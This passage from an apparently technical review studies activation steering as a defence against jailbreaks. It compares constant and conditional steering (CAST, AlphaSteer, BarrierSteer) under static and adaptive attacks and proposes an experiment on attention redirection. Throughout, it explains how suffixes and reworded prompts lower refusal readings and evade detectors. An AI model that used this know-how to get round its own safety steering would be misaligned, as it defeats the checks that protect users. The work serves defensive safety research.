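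The closest evidence that sinks affect refusal comes from changes to the model. *Surgery* (2026) studied fine-tuning on harmful examples and sorted heads into positive and negative groups by "sink divergence", a measure based on their use of the sink. As the share of harmful examples rose, more heads moved from negative to positive. Switching off the positive heads after fine-tuning made the model less harmful, while switching off the negative heads made it more harmful. How a head uses the sink is therefore related to its role in refusal, at least when training has changed the weights.

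Shi and colleagues weakened the sink in a Qwen 3 4B fine-tuned for safety. Masking 70% of the first token's entries lowered the model's score on Sorry-Bench (lower is safer) from 3.18 to 2.74 and raised its score on XSTest, a test for over-refusal (higher is better), from 66.2 to 74.0. Neither study steered a model or attacked one with prompts that redirect attention. A direct test would steer a model and compare how much attention its refusal-writing heads give the first token on plain requests, failed attacks and successful attacks.

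## Why an intact steering signal can still fail to produce refusal

A language model can comply with a harmful request even when every attention head writes the steering vector at full strength. Refusal depends on both the steering vector and the evidence of harm that heads copy from the prompt. If a jailbreak removes enough of that evidence, the usual amount of steering may not be enough to produce refusal.

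### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a model refuses whenever a score reaches 1.5, and that the score is the sum of what one head copies from the prompt and what steering adds:

score = a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ + c

Here aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, eⱼ is the evidence of harm at that token (negative if the token's content favours compliance), and c is steering's contribution.

A plain harmful prompt puts half the head's attention on a request worth 4 and the rest on tokens worth 0. It scores 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, so the model refuses without any steering. Now add a suffix that takes 90% of the attention and leaves 5% on the request. If the suffix is worth −1, the score is:

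0.05 × 4 + 0.90 × (−1) = −0.7

Steering must add at least 2.2 to restore refusal of the attacked prompt. But adding 1.5 makes the model refuse a harmless prompt that scores 0, so no constant strength works for both prompts. If the suffix instead contributes 0, the attacked prompt scores 0.2, and any strength from 1.3 to just under 1.5 works for both.

| Prompt | Attention on request | Attention on suffix | Score without steering | Steering needed for refusal |
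|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | – | – | 0 | 1.5 |
| Plain harmful | 50% | – | 2.0 | 0 |
| Attack, suffix worth 0 | 5% | 90% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Attack, suffix worth −1 | 5% | 90% | −0.7 | 2.2 |

This model is simplified, because real refusal involves many heads and layers, as well as nonlinear MLPs. But in practice, researchers treat refusal as a threshold. To screen prompts, Arditi and colleagues added up the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a refusal and converted the total P to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is zero when P is one half. They discarded harmful prompts that scored below zero and harmless prompts that scored above it.

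### Redirection with and without contrary content

A constant steering strength works only if it raises the attacked prompt's score to the refusal threshold and leaves every harmless prompt below it. In the simplified model, such a strength exists exactly when the attacked prompt scores higher than every harmless prompt before steering, whatever the threshold is. An attack can therefore remove nearly all the evidence of harm and still fail, as long as the prompt retains slightly more than any harmless prompt has.

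Redirecting attention to tokens that contribute 0 shrinks the evidence but can't by itself make it negative. The attacked prompt therefore still scores above a harmless prompt with a score of 0, though perhaps by very little.

Some harmless prompts probably score above 0. XSTest, the over-refusal test, has 250 safe questions that look unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. If such a question scores 0.5, the operator has to keep the strength below 1.0 for the model to answer it, but refusing the attack with the neutral suffix takes a strength of 1.3. Redirection alone can therefore defeat constant steering if the operator also wants the model to answer borderline questions.

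Contrary content can lower an attacked prompt's score below that of even the most innocuous harmless prompt, but only if it receives enough attention. Suppose the request (worth 4) and the suffix (worth −1) share all the attention. With an even split, the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the model still refuses even without steering. The score falls below 0 only if the suffix gets more than 80% of the attention.

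Real jailbreak text may count both for and against refusal. Yin and colleagues found that it counted against refusal in one group of attention heads and for it in another. The value of −1 is therefore an assumption about the net effect, which nobody has measured in these terms.

### Steering only the prompts that look harmful

The usual answer to over-refusal is conditional steering, which sets the strength according to what the model's activations show about the prompt. An early version is CAST, short for Conditional Activation Steering, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built from two vectors. A condition vector detects harmful prompts, and a refusal vector v changes the reply:

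h ← h + f(h)αv

The switch f(h) is 1 if the activation's similarity to the condition vector passes a cut-off, and 0 otherwise. CAST makes this check once, while the model reads the prompt. If the check succeeds, CAST adds the refusal vector at every later step of the reply.

To find the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and took the direction that best captured the differences between the two groups. They then used a search to choose the layer, the similarity cut-off, and whether CAST would steer above or below it. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, CAST steered when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

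The table gives the percentage of prompts that each of seven models refused. The test used 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, all new to CAST.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: constant | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: constant | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
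| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Constant steering made most of the models refuse nearly everything. CAST kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and removed almost all the over-refusal. But six of the seven models refused harmful prompts 7 to 16 percentage points less often with CAST than with constant steering. CAST's check probably missed some of these prompts, even though they were plain requests with no jailbreak.

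The check can also mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied CAST to three newer models, and none of them solved any problem from two maths tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the maths problems fell on the harmful side of the cut-off. Lee and colleagues had used everyday instructions as their harmless examples, which evidently weren't enough for the rule to classify maths problems correctly.

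In the same comparison, constant steering blocked nearly every attack, but it also cut Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on XSTest from 92.4% to 4.0%. The model's accuracy on school maths fell much less, from 81% to 65%, which fits the idea that borderline questions lie closer to the threshold. But Qwen 2.5 7B still complied with 71.6% of XSTest, while its accuracy on school maths fell from 96% to 1%. A single threshold can't explain both results, so strong steering probably also damages a model's abilities in ways unrelated to refusal.

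### How AlphaSteer sets its strength

AlphaSteer replaces CAST's switch with a strength that varies continuously. For each steered layer, it learns a matrix Δ that turns the current activation h into a steering vector:

h ← h + λΔh

The number λ sets the overall strength. Ideally, Δh is zero for harmless prompts and equals a refusal vector r for harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues computed r by the difference-of-means method from 720 malicious prompts, comparing those the model refused with those it answered.

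**Leaving harmless prompts alone.** Sheng and colleagues collected activations at the last token of about 14,000 harmless prompts and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. They required that:

ΔH_b = 0

Every row of Δ must therefore be at right angles to every harmless activation. The vectors that satisfy this condition form the left null space of H_b.

To find the null space of H_b, they decomposed H_bH_bᵀ, which has the same null space and whose size depends only on the number of entries in an activation, not on the number of prompts. The null spaces match because, for any vector x, xᵀH_bH_bᵀx is the squared length of H_bᵀx, which is zero only when x is at right angles to every harmless activation.

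The decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions. Each comes with an eigenvalue, which shows how strongly the harmless activations extend along that direction. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero in practice, so Sheng and colleagues typically treated the smallest 60% as zero. With those directions as the columns of a matrix Û, they formed the projection:

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying an activation by P removes the part that lies along the main directions of activations from harmless prompts. AlphaSteer sets Δ = Δ̃P, so that part has no effect on Δ's output, whatever Δ̃ is.

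**Steering harmful prompts.** The remaining task is to choose Δ̃. Sheng and colleagues placed the activations of 2,000 malicious prompts in a matrix H_m and made a matrix R in which every column is r. They then minimised:

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term measures how far the steering vectors are from r, and the second discourages large entries, which might fit the training prompts too closely. This problem has an exact solution:

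Δ̃ = RH_mᵀPᵀ(PH_mH_mᵀPᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which extends matrix inversion to matrices that have no ordinary inverse. Computing the solution for Llama 3.1 8B took 90 seconds, while training the model to refuse, with the same amount of data, took 20 minutes.

The formula becomes simpler because all the columns of R are the same. The steering vector reduces to:

Δh = (w · h)r

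Here w is a fixed vector that depends only on the training data. AlphaSteer therefore always steers along r, and the prompt affects only the strength, λ(w · h), where w · h acts as a measure of how harmful the prompt looks.

For example, let the harmless activations be (3, 0) and (5, 0), and let a harmful one be (4, 2). The harmless activations are nonzero only in the first entry, so P keeps only the second. Without the α term, w is (0, 0.5). The reading is 0 for both harmless prompts and 1 for the harmful one, so the harmful prompt gets the full refusal vector.

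Activations from real harmless prompts don't lie entirely in the directions that P removes. For Llama 3.1 8B, Sheng and colleagues found that these directions accounted for 95.9% to 99.3% of the squared length of new harmless activations, depending on the layer. The remaining 0.7% to 4.1% corresponds to roughly 8% to 20% of an activation's length, which can still produce a little steering.

This method generalised better than CAST's cut-off. Removing all maths problems from the harmless training data barely changed Llama's accuracy on both maths tests. But choosing the size of the null space still means balancing safety against over-refusal. Treating 99% of the eigenvalues as zero, instead of 60%, blocked more attacks but reduced compliance on XSTest from 91.2% to 78.0% and accuracy on school maths from 84% to 33%.

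### When redirection lowers the reading

Conditional steering can work in the case where no constant strength did. In the threshold example, suppose steering adds 2.5 times the reading to the score. The attack with the contrary suffix needs an added 2.2 to trigger refusal, so the model refuses if the reading is at least 0.88. The model still answers a harmless prompt that scores 0 if its reading is below 0.6.

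The weakness is that the prompt now influences the strength of steering. Attention heads supply much of the information at the last token, so drawing their attention away from the request can lower the reading as well as the refusal score. Suppose the neutral suffix lowers the reading to 0.1:

| Steering | Amount added | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength of 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.60 | Refuses |
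| 2.5 × reading | 0.25 | 0.45 | Complies |
| On–off switch with a cut-off of 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | Complies |

In this case, the prompt lowers the steering strength, so conditional steering fails against an attack that a constant strength would have stopped. This happens even if the operator adds the vector to every token, as in the earlier case where the attention weights cancel.

AlphaSteer's reading can be negative because w · h has no lower limit. A reading of −0.2 would subtract 0.5 from the score and push the model towards compliance. An operator could prevent this by treating negative readings as zero.

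Attacks probably lower readings at the end of the prompt. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that under attack the request contributes almost nothing there, and Arditi and colleagues found only a weak signal along the refusal direction.

However, AlphaSteer's vector w can pick up anything that distinguishes the malicious training prompts from harmless text, not only the refusal direction. Half of those malicious prompts came from a collection of jailbreaks, so an attack might hide the request and still raise the reading through other features. This may help explain why AlphaSteer resisted most of the attacks in its authors' tests, even though it learned from activations at the last token.

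Applying the rule separately at every position wouldn't solve the problem. The request's tokens might get strong steering and the suffix's tokens almost none, so redirecting attention to the suffix would weaken the steered signal much as it does when an operator steers only the request.

### Reading tokens that a suffix cannot change

A rule can avoid this problem by taking its reading at the request's tokens. The causal mask stops a suffix from changing the activations there, so the reading is the same with and without the suffix. In the example, the reading would still be 1, so the rule would add the full 2.5 and raise the result under the contrary-suffix attack from −0.7 to 1.8.

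The end of the user's instruction also seems to be a good place to detect harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activations at the instruction's last token grouped harmful requests together whether or not the model refused them, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers, grouped requests by whether the model refused them.

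The two positions also give different steering vectors. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. But when Zhao and colleagues asked a model whether a harmless request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally didn't.

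Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high. Zhao and colleagues used this to build Latent Guard, which classifies prompts from activations at the end of the instruction. In Qwen 2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Latent Guard doesn't steer the model, but a conditional steering rule could use the same harmfulness reading.

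The position has to be exact. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also compared neighbouring tokens and found that only the last token of the instruction tracked harmfulness in all the models. Suffixes are therefore a problem again, because software that looks for the end of the user's message will pick the last token of the suffix instead of the last token of the request. The causal mask doesn't protect that token, since it can attend to the rest of the suffix.

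| Method | Tokens used to build the rule | Can a suffix change the reading there? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steering | None | There is no reading to change |
| CAST | All prompt tokens, averaged | Yes |
| AlphaSteer | Last prompt token | Yes |
| Latent Guard | Last token of the instruction | Yes, if the suffix counts as part of the instruction |

Averaging over all tokens protects part of the reading, since the request's own tokens stay the same. But a suffix can dilute the average without redirecting any attention. If 20 request tokens each have a reading of 1 and 20 suffix tokens each have a reading of 0, the average is 0.5. Lee and colleagues note that averaging could make the result depend on prompt length, and suggest that the last token may work better for long prompts. Using only the last token would remove the dilution but expose the whole reading to redirection.

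An operator who can't tell where the request ends could take the highest reading anywhere in the user's message. A suffix could raise this maximum but never lower it.

The drawback is more false alarms, partly because the causal mask also keeps the model from using later words in the request. At the word "kill", for example, it can't yet use "a Python process". Long messages would also trigger the rule more often. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless 500-token message would have a 39% chance of at least one. Zhao and colleagues' finding about neighbouring tokens suggests that readings in the middle of a request would be less reliable too.

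### Text before the request and other ways to mislead a rule

Reading the request's tokens doesn't protect against text placed before them. Nor does it help if the attack rewords the request itself.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness reading at the last instruction token and the refusal reading at a template token after it. They did this for three published jailbreaks, none of them an optimised suffix. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks changed the readings in three different ways:

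| Jailbreak | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Below zero | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |

A rule that steers only when the harmfulness reading is high would miss PAIR and CodeAttack, and one that uses only the refusal reading would miss DAN and CodeAttack. Steering when either reading is high would catch PAIR and DAN but still miss CodeAttack. The two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly unrelated in late layers, so an operator who wants two distinct readings has to take them from late layers.

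A harmfulness reading can also reflect features of the prompt that are unrelated to harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined harm directions from the last instruction token in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the readings depended largely on which token ended the instruction. A useful signal remained after the study corrected for this, but an operator would need harmful and harmless training prompts with similar endings. Otherwise, a different final token could change the reading even if the request stayed the same.

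A conditional rule could also keep checking after the reply begins and start steering partway through. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and found that signs of harm had returned. The readings for DAN and PAIR were close to those for ordinary harmful answers, while CodeAttack's were weaker but still distinct from those for harmless answers. In an unsteered model, this signal comes too late to stop the answer. CAST would miss it because it checks only once, while the model processes the prompt.

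## What robustness tests of steered models show

Steering stops most jailbreaks that researchers wrote without steering in mind. When attackers target the steered model itself, their success rate ranges from almost zero to about the same as without steering. But most of these tests steer the residual stream and count refusals without tracking where attention heads attend, so they can't show whether redirected attention explains the successful attacks.

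### Static attacks

Sheng and colleagues ran seven static attacks on 100 harmful questions against three models, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They steered the models' middle layers with AlphaSteer, which varies its strength with the prompt, at an overall setting of 0.5 for Llama, 0.45 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma. They also tested CAST, and AlphaSteer's refusal vector at a constant strength. The table gives attack success in per cent. Over-refusal is the percentage of XSTest's safe questions that the model did not comply with.

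| Model | Steering | All seven attacks | Optimised suffixes only | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 52 | 42 | 7.6 |
| | Constant | 0 | 0 | 96.0 |
| | CAST | 19 | 1 | 10.0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 8 | 3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 79 | 78 | 2.8 |
| | Constant | 0 | 0 | 28.4 |
| | CAST | 33 | 4 | 6.4 |
| | AlphaSteer | 3 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 75 | 25 | 18.0 |
| | Constant | 1 | 0 | 94.0 |
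| | CAST | 27 | 17 | 23.6 |
| | AlphaSteer | 2 | 0 | 20.8 |

Optimised suffixes, the attacks with the best evidence of redirecting attention, almost never worked against AlphaSteer or the constant vector. AlphaSteer's worst result was on Llama, where an attack called Cipher succeeded 37% of the time. The constant vector stopped that attack every time. Both methods push along the same direction, so AlphaSteer probably steered those prompts too weakly.

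AlphaSteer also worked on Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in which Cheng and colleagues traced refusal steering through attention values. Average attack success over six sets of harmful prompts fell from 37% to 6%, while over-refusal rose only from 3.2% to 5.6%. None of the six sets included optimised suffixes.

Results on reasoning models are patchier. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained five reasoning models to keep the same activations at the template tokens whether a harmful request came plainly or as a jailbreak. They then took the average difference between the trained and original models' activations at those tokens and added it to the original model's later layers as a steering vector. The test used static jailbreaks for 98 harmful behaviours not covered in training.

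| Model | Strength | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 61.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | 100.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 10 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 99.0 | 56.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72.4 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10 | 33.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 53.2 | not reported |

The strengths aren't comparable between models, because the vectors have different lengths. Steering raised Gemma's refusal rate on the jailbreaks from about 7% to 34%, but two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. Higher strengths produced empty answers, and the model became unstable from a strength of about 50. Shah and colleagues think other layers or token positions might work better. The 34% therefore comes from one vector at one strength and isn't a limit on steering Gemma. Phi-4's figures are also uncertain, because some of its answers were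 empty.

Activation capping is a kind of steering that keeps an activation's component along some direction within a limit, rather than adding a fixed amount. It changes only activations beyond the limit, and the correction grows as a prompt pushes them further past it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with jailbreaks that give the model a persona. Capping along the Assistant Axis, a direction associated with the model's default character, prevented more harmful answers than capping along the main direction of variation between personas, even though the two directions were very similar and had similar effects in ordinary steering. A vector's effect on everyday behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to its robustness.

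### Steering strength and over-refusal

A steered model can resist every attack because it refuses nearly everything. Two tests of a constant vector on Gemma 2 9B had very different results. In Sheng and colleagues' test, the vector cut attack success from 75% to 1% but raised over-refusal from 18% to 94%. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a constant vector at layer 20 left attack success at 19% and raised over-refusal only from 28% to 31%.

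Strength may not be the whole explanation, because the vectors came from different data and the attacks differed. Neither test shows how well a constant vector would work if an operator allowed, say, 10% more over-refusal. The Qwen 3 8B result in Shah and colleagues' test comes closer. At strength 5, the model refused 61% of the jailbreaks and none of the harmless prompts, though these harmless prompts were probably easier than XSTest's borderline questions.

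### Vectors meant for other behaviours

Steering can also weaken refusal by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They computed each vector from pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, with one answer showing the trait and the other its opposite. They then added the vectors, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, to the residual streams of Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

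On plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, most steering vectors changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. With either of two simple static attacks, the changes often exceeded 30 points, ranging from an increase of 57 to a decrease of 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, while a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them less successful.

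The explanation that Li and colleagues give is that these vectors overlap with the refusal direction. For each vector v, they measured how fast attack success changed with steering strength:

slope = (attack success at 1.5 − attack success at −1.5) / 3

Under one of the attacks, the correlation between the slopes and each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. In Qwen 2.5 32B, an extra 0.1 of similarity was associated with a slope about 19 points lower, so raising the steering strength by 1 would cut attack success by about 19 points more. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no clear relationship.

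A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the effect, so Li and colleagues removed it from each vector:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If v is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then v′ is (0, 4). In the five larger models, removing the overlap with r reduced the average change in attack success by about 15% to 25%. Measuring the overlap therefore works much better for identifying dangerous vectors than removing it does for making them safe. This may be because refusal depends on several directions, or because later layers can turn what remains of the vector back into a change along r.

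The overlap also affects harmless prompts. A vector aligned with the refusal direction sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models, while one pointing the other way reduced them. An operator who combines safety steering with a vector for the model's personality could therefore cancel some of the safety steering even without an attack.

### Adaptive attacks

Tran and colleagues tested their own method, BarrierSteer, on four models. It uses small neural networks to score the activations in a model's reply, with positive scores for safe activations and negative scores for unsafe ones. At each new token, it checks the score b(h) of the activation h in layer 20. If the score is negative, it changes the step u from the previous token's activation as little as possible while meeting this condition:

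∇b(h) · u + αb(h) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b(h) points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Suppose the activation is a single number with b(h) = h, and it moves from 1 to −2, a step of −3. The condition becomes u ≥ 2α, so BarrierSteer replaces that step with a step of 2α. The activation then ends up at 1.02 if α is 0.01 and at 3 if α is 1.

The static column averages results across nine attack methods. The adaptive attack optimised its prompts against each defended model. All figures are percentages, and BarrierSteer's are for α = 0.01.

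| Model | Steering | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 19.5 | 70.0 | 28.0 |
| | Constant vector | 19.0 | 62.0 | 31.2 |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.0 | 53.0 | 32.0 |
| Ministral 8B | None | 51.2 | 74.0 | 20.4 |
| | Constant vector | 51.3 | 78.0 | 17.2 |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.8 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 6.1 | 72.0 | 41.6 |
| | Constant vector | 6.5 | 70.0 | 41.6 |
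| | BarrierSteer | 1.3 | 1.6 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | None | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 |
| | Constant vector | 19.1 | 58.0 | 32.0 |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 |

On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped every static attack but fewer than half of the adaptive ones, with large differences between training runs. Tran and colleagues had trained BarrierSteer on the same nine attack methods used in the static test, applied to other harmful behaviours, which probably helped it there. They used the adaptive attack only for testing. SaP, an earlier method that separates safe and unsafe activations with straight boundaries, shows the same gap. On Qwen 2 1.5B, SaP cut static attack success from 24% to 5%, while adaptive attack success stayed at about 63%.

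Varying BarrierSteer's strength on that model shows how little a static test can reveal:

| Strength α | Static attacks (%) | Adaptive attack (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 |

All four settings look nearly perfect against static attacks, but they differ in how well they resist the adaptive attack. The last gains in robustness came with much more over-refusal. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 56% at the lowest strength to 38% at the highest.

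Conditional steering might make an adaptive attacker's job easier because, as discussed in the previous section, a prompt that lowers the reading also lowers the steering strength. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found this in a transformer. When a detector decided whether to steer, an adaptive suffix attack raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%. When steering was always on, attack success was 2.3%.

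Sheng and colleagues' adaptive test gave the opposite result. Their attacker had access to the model's internals and succeeded 42.5% of the time without steering, 20.5% with the constant vector and 4.5% with AlphaSteer. Targeting a detector doesn't help an attacker when steering is always on, so the two tests may have tested different parts of the defence. Sheng and colleagues' attack was also fairly weak. Shah and colleagues trained adaptive attackers that succeeded against undefended models 88% to 100% of the time, but the only defended models they used them on were the retrained ones, not the steered ones.

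The detector that triggers steering also matters. Bosco and Srinivasan attacked Falcon-Mamba, which carries information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. The detector caught all 100 attacked prompts, and steering cut attack success from 15% to 1%. Leaving steering always on did not change the static results but raised over-refusal from 12% to 86%.

Steering can also protect AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B with an attacker that repeatedly rewrote its text against the defended agent. Steering reduced the share of successful attacks from 67.3% to 17.5%. The attacker's starting texts alone succeeded 14.7% of the time against the steered agent, so rewriting them added less than 3 percentage points, compared with about 7 against each of the two strongest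 rival defences. The starting texts that still worked are evidently a bigger problem for this method than the rewriting.

### Steering what attention writes

Bosco and Srinivasan came closest to testing value-only steering under attack when they added a refusal vector to the output of the attention layers in two transformers. This has the same immediate effect as steering the values of every token that the heads can attend to, so the attention weights in that layer can't change how much of the vector the model receives.

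Steering was applied to eight layers whenever the detector flagged a prompt. It reduced the success rate of one static attack from 98% to 14% on Mistral 7B and from 25% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Over-refusal didn't increase, though the detector was trained on the same kind of harmless prompts used to measure it. On Mistral, optimised suffixes succeeded on 41% of requests without steering and 18% with it. Steering did not help Mistral against a roleplay attack.

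Steering that attention weights can't dilute still failed against about one in five suffix attacks. The steered signal may have been too weak to make up for the missing evidence of harm, or the detector may have missed those prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan found that their method did no better than a rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires, so how often attacks succeed against the method depends heavily on the detector.

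The control experiments also give little reason to think that the attention output is a special place to steer. In Mistral, steering along the same direction with equal strength gave an attack success rate of 15% at the attention output and 23% in the residual stream, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. A direction computed from the residual stream did much worse, with 48% of attacks succeeding. Where the vector was computed seemed to matter more than where it was added. Steering the MLP outputs worked at least as well as steering the attention output in Mistral, and nearly as well in Llama.

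### Why these results do not isolate attention

Measuring attack success does not show why a model steered in the residual stream refused or complied. If it refused, the steered values may have carried the signal despite redirected attention, or the vector may have reached the MLPs directly. If it complied, the steered signal may have weakened, the evidence of harm may have disappeared, or the attack may have worked in a way unrelated to attention.

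Shah and colleagues' jailbreaks reword the harmful request, so the original request isn't in the prompt for an attention head to attend to. Gemma's low refusal rate in that test is therefore not evidence that redirected attention defeats steering. Suffix attacks do redirect attention in other experiments, but the size of the effect varies greatly from one suffix to the next.

Studies also differ in which tokens they steer, and this is sometimes unclear. BarrierSteer corrects activations while the model writes its reply, so the prompt tokens are unsteered and a suffix could draw attention to them and away from the steered reply tokens. Li and colleagues say in one place that they add their vectors to the prompt tokens and in another that they add them at all positions after the prompt. The difference matters little for their main finding, but it determines whether the attention weights cancel.

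Scoring methods can also give misleading results. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a version of CAST on Falcon-Mamba that appeared to raise attack success to 100%, but only about 10% of the answers to harmful prompts were coherent, and the judge had counted the incoherent ones as compliance. Shah and colleagues identified refusals by their opening words, which can miss answers that decline in some other way.

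### The missing experiment

A direct test would steer the same attention heads through their values, their queries, or both. Each method would apply at every token so that they all have the same coverage. An unsteered model would provide the baseline, and ordinary residual-stream steering would allow comparison with earlier work. Gemma 2 2B would be a good first model because Cheng and colleagues have mapped refusal steering in it, and Ben-Tov and colleagues have measured how 1,200 suffixes affect it.

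To match over-refusal across methods, the researchers would adjust each method's strength until the model refused the same share of borderline harmless questions, for example 10%, and then check the setting on new questions. Query steering may never reach that share, because it can only change the mixture of content that a head copies. In that case, the fair comparison is at the highest share it does reach. The researchers would also check every answer for coherence.

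Each model would face the same static attacks, with random suffixes of the same length as a control. After the researchers had finalized the steering, the adaptive attacker would get an equal budget against each steered model. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% and a 15% attack success rate, at the 5% significance level, requires about 680 requests per method, many more than most of these studies used. The 741 instructions that Ben-Tov and colleagues used would be enough.

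At the template tokens, the researchers would record each head's attention to the request, the suffix, the template and the first token. They would record the steered term separately from the other content the head writes. The steered term should stay constant with value steering and ordinary softmax, so recording it there is mainly a check that the method works as intended. The term can fall with residual-stream steering or in models with learned sinks or gates.

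To test whether redirected attention causes steering to fail, the researchers would restore the attention weights from a prompt without an attack. The best source is the same request with a random suffix of equal length, because its tokens line up one to one with those of the attacked prompt. They would run the steered model on this prompt, store the weights that refusal-related heads use at the template tokens, and then run the attacked prompt with those weights in place. As a control, they would restore the weights of the same number of random heads.

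Attention weights from the plain request would be less informative. They give the suffix no attention, so restoring them in every head would make the template tokens' activations almost identical to those for the plain request. The model would probably refuse, but that wouldn't show whether the suffix had worked by drawing attention away from the request or through the suffix's content.

Researchers could also do the reverse and put the attack's attention weights into the run with the random suffix. This would test whether redirection is enough to defeat steering when the suffix contains nothing that favours compliance. In the earlier threshold model, the request has a value of 4, the attacking suffix −1 and all other text 0, and the model refuses at 1.5. With a random suffix, the request might get 50% of the attention and the suffix 10%, compared with 5% and 90% under attack.

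| Attention weights from | Suffix content from | Score when steering adds 1.0 | Score when steering adds 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random suffix | Random suffix | 3.0 (refuses) | 3.4 (refuses) |
| Random suffix | Attack | 2.9 (refuses) | 3.3 (refuses) |
| Attack | Random suffix | 1.2 (complies) | 1.6 (refuses) |
| Attack | Attack | 0.3 (complies) | 0.7 (complies) |

Redirecting attention is enough to defeat steering at the lower strength, but at the higher strength the attack also depends on the suffix's content. The steered term is constant down each column, so attack success alone would not show this difference.

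The recordings and the restored attention together would separate the main explanations:

| What happens under attack | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Attention moves, but the model still refuses | Steering makes up for the lost evidence of harm |
| The steered term falls, and restoring attention brings back both the term and refusal | Redirection probably weakens the steered signal, although some of the recovery could come from the request's content |
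| The steered term stays constant, and restoring attention brings back refusal | Redirection defeats steering by removing other evidence or adding contrary content |
| The model complies, and restoring attention makes no difference | The attack works through other heads, the MLPs or the start of the reply |
| Attention hardly moves | The attack doesn't test the question |

In the second case, researchers could settle the remaining doubt by holding the steered term at its original size while leaving attention redirected. If the model then refuses, the weaker signal caused the earlier failure to refuse.

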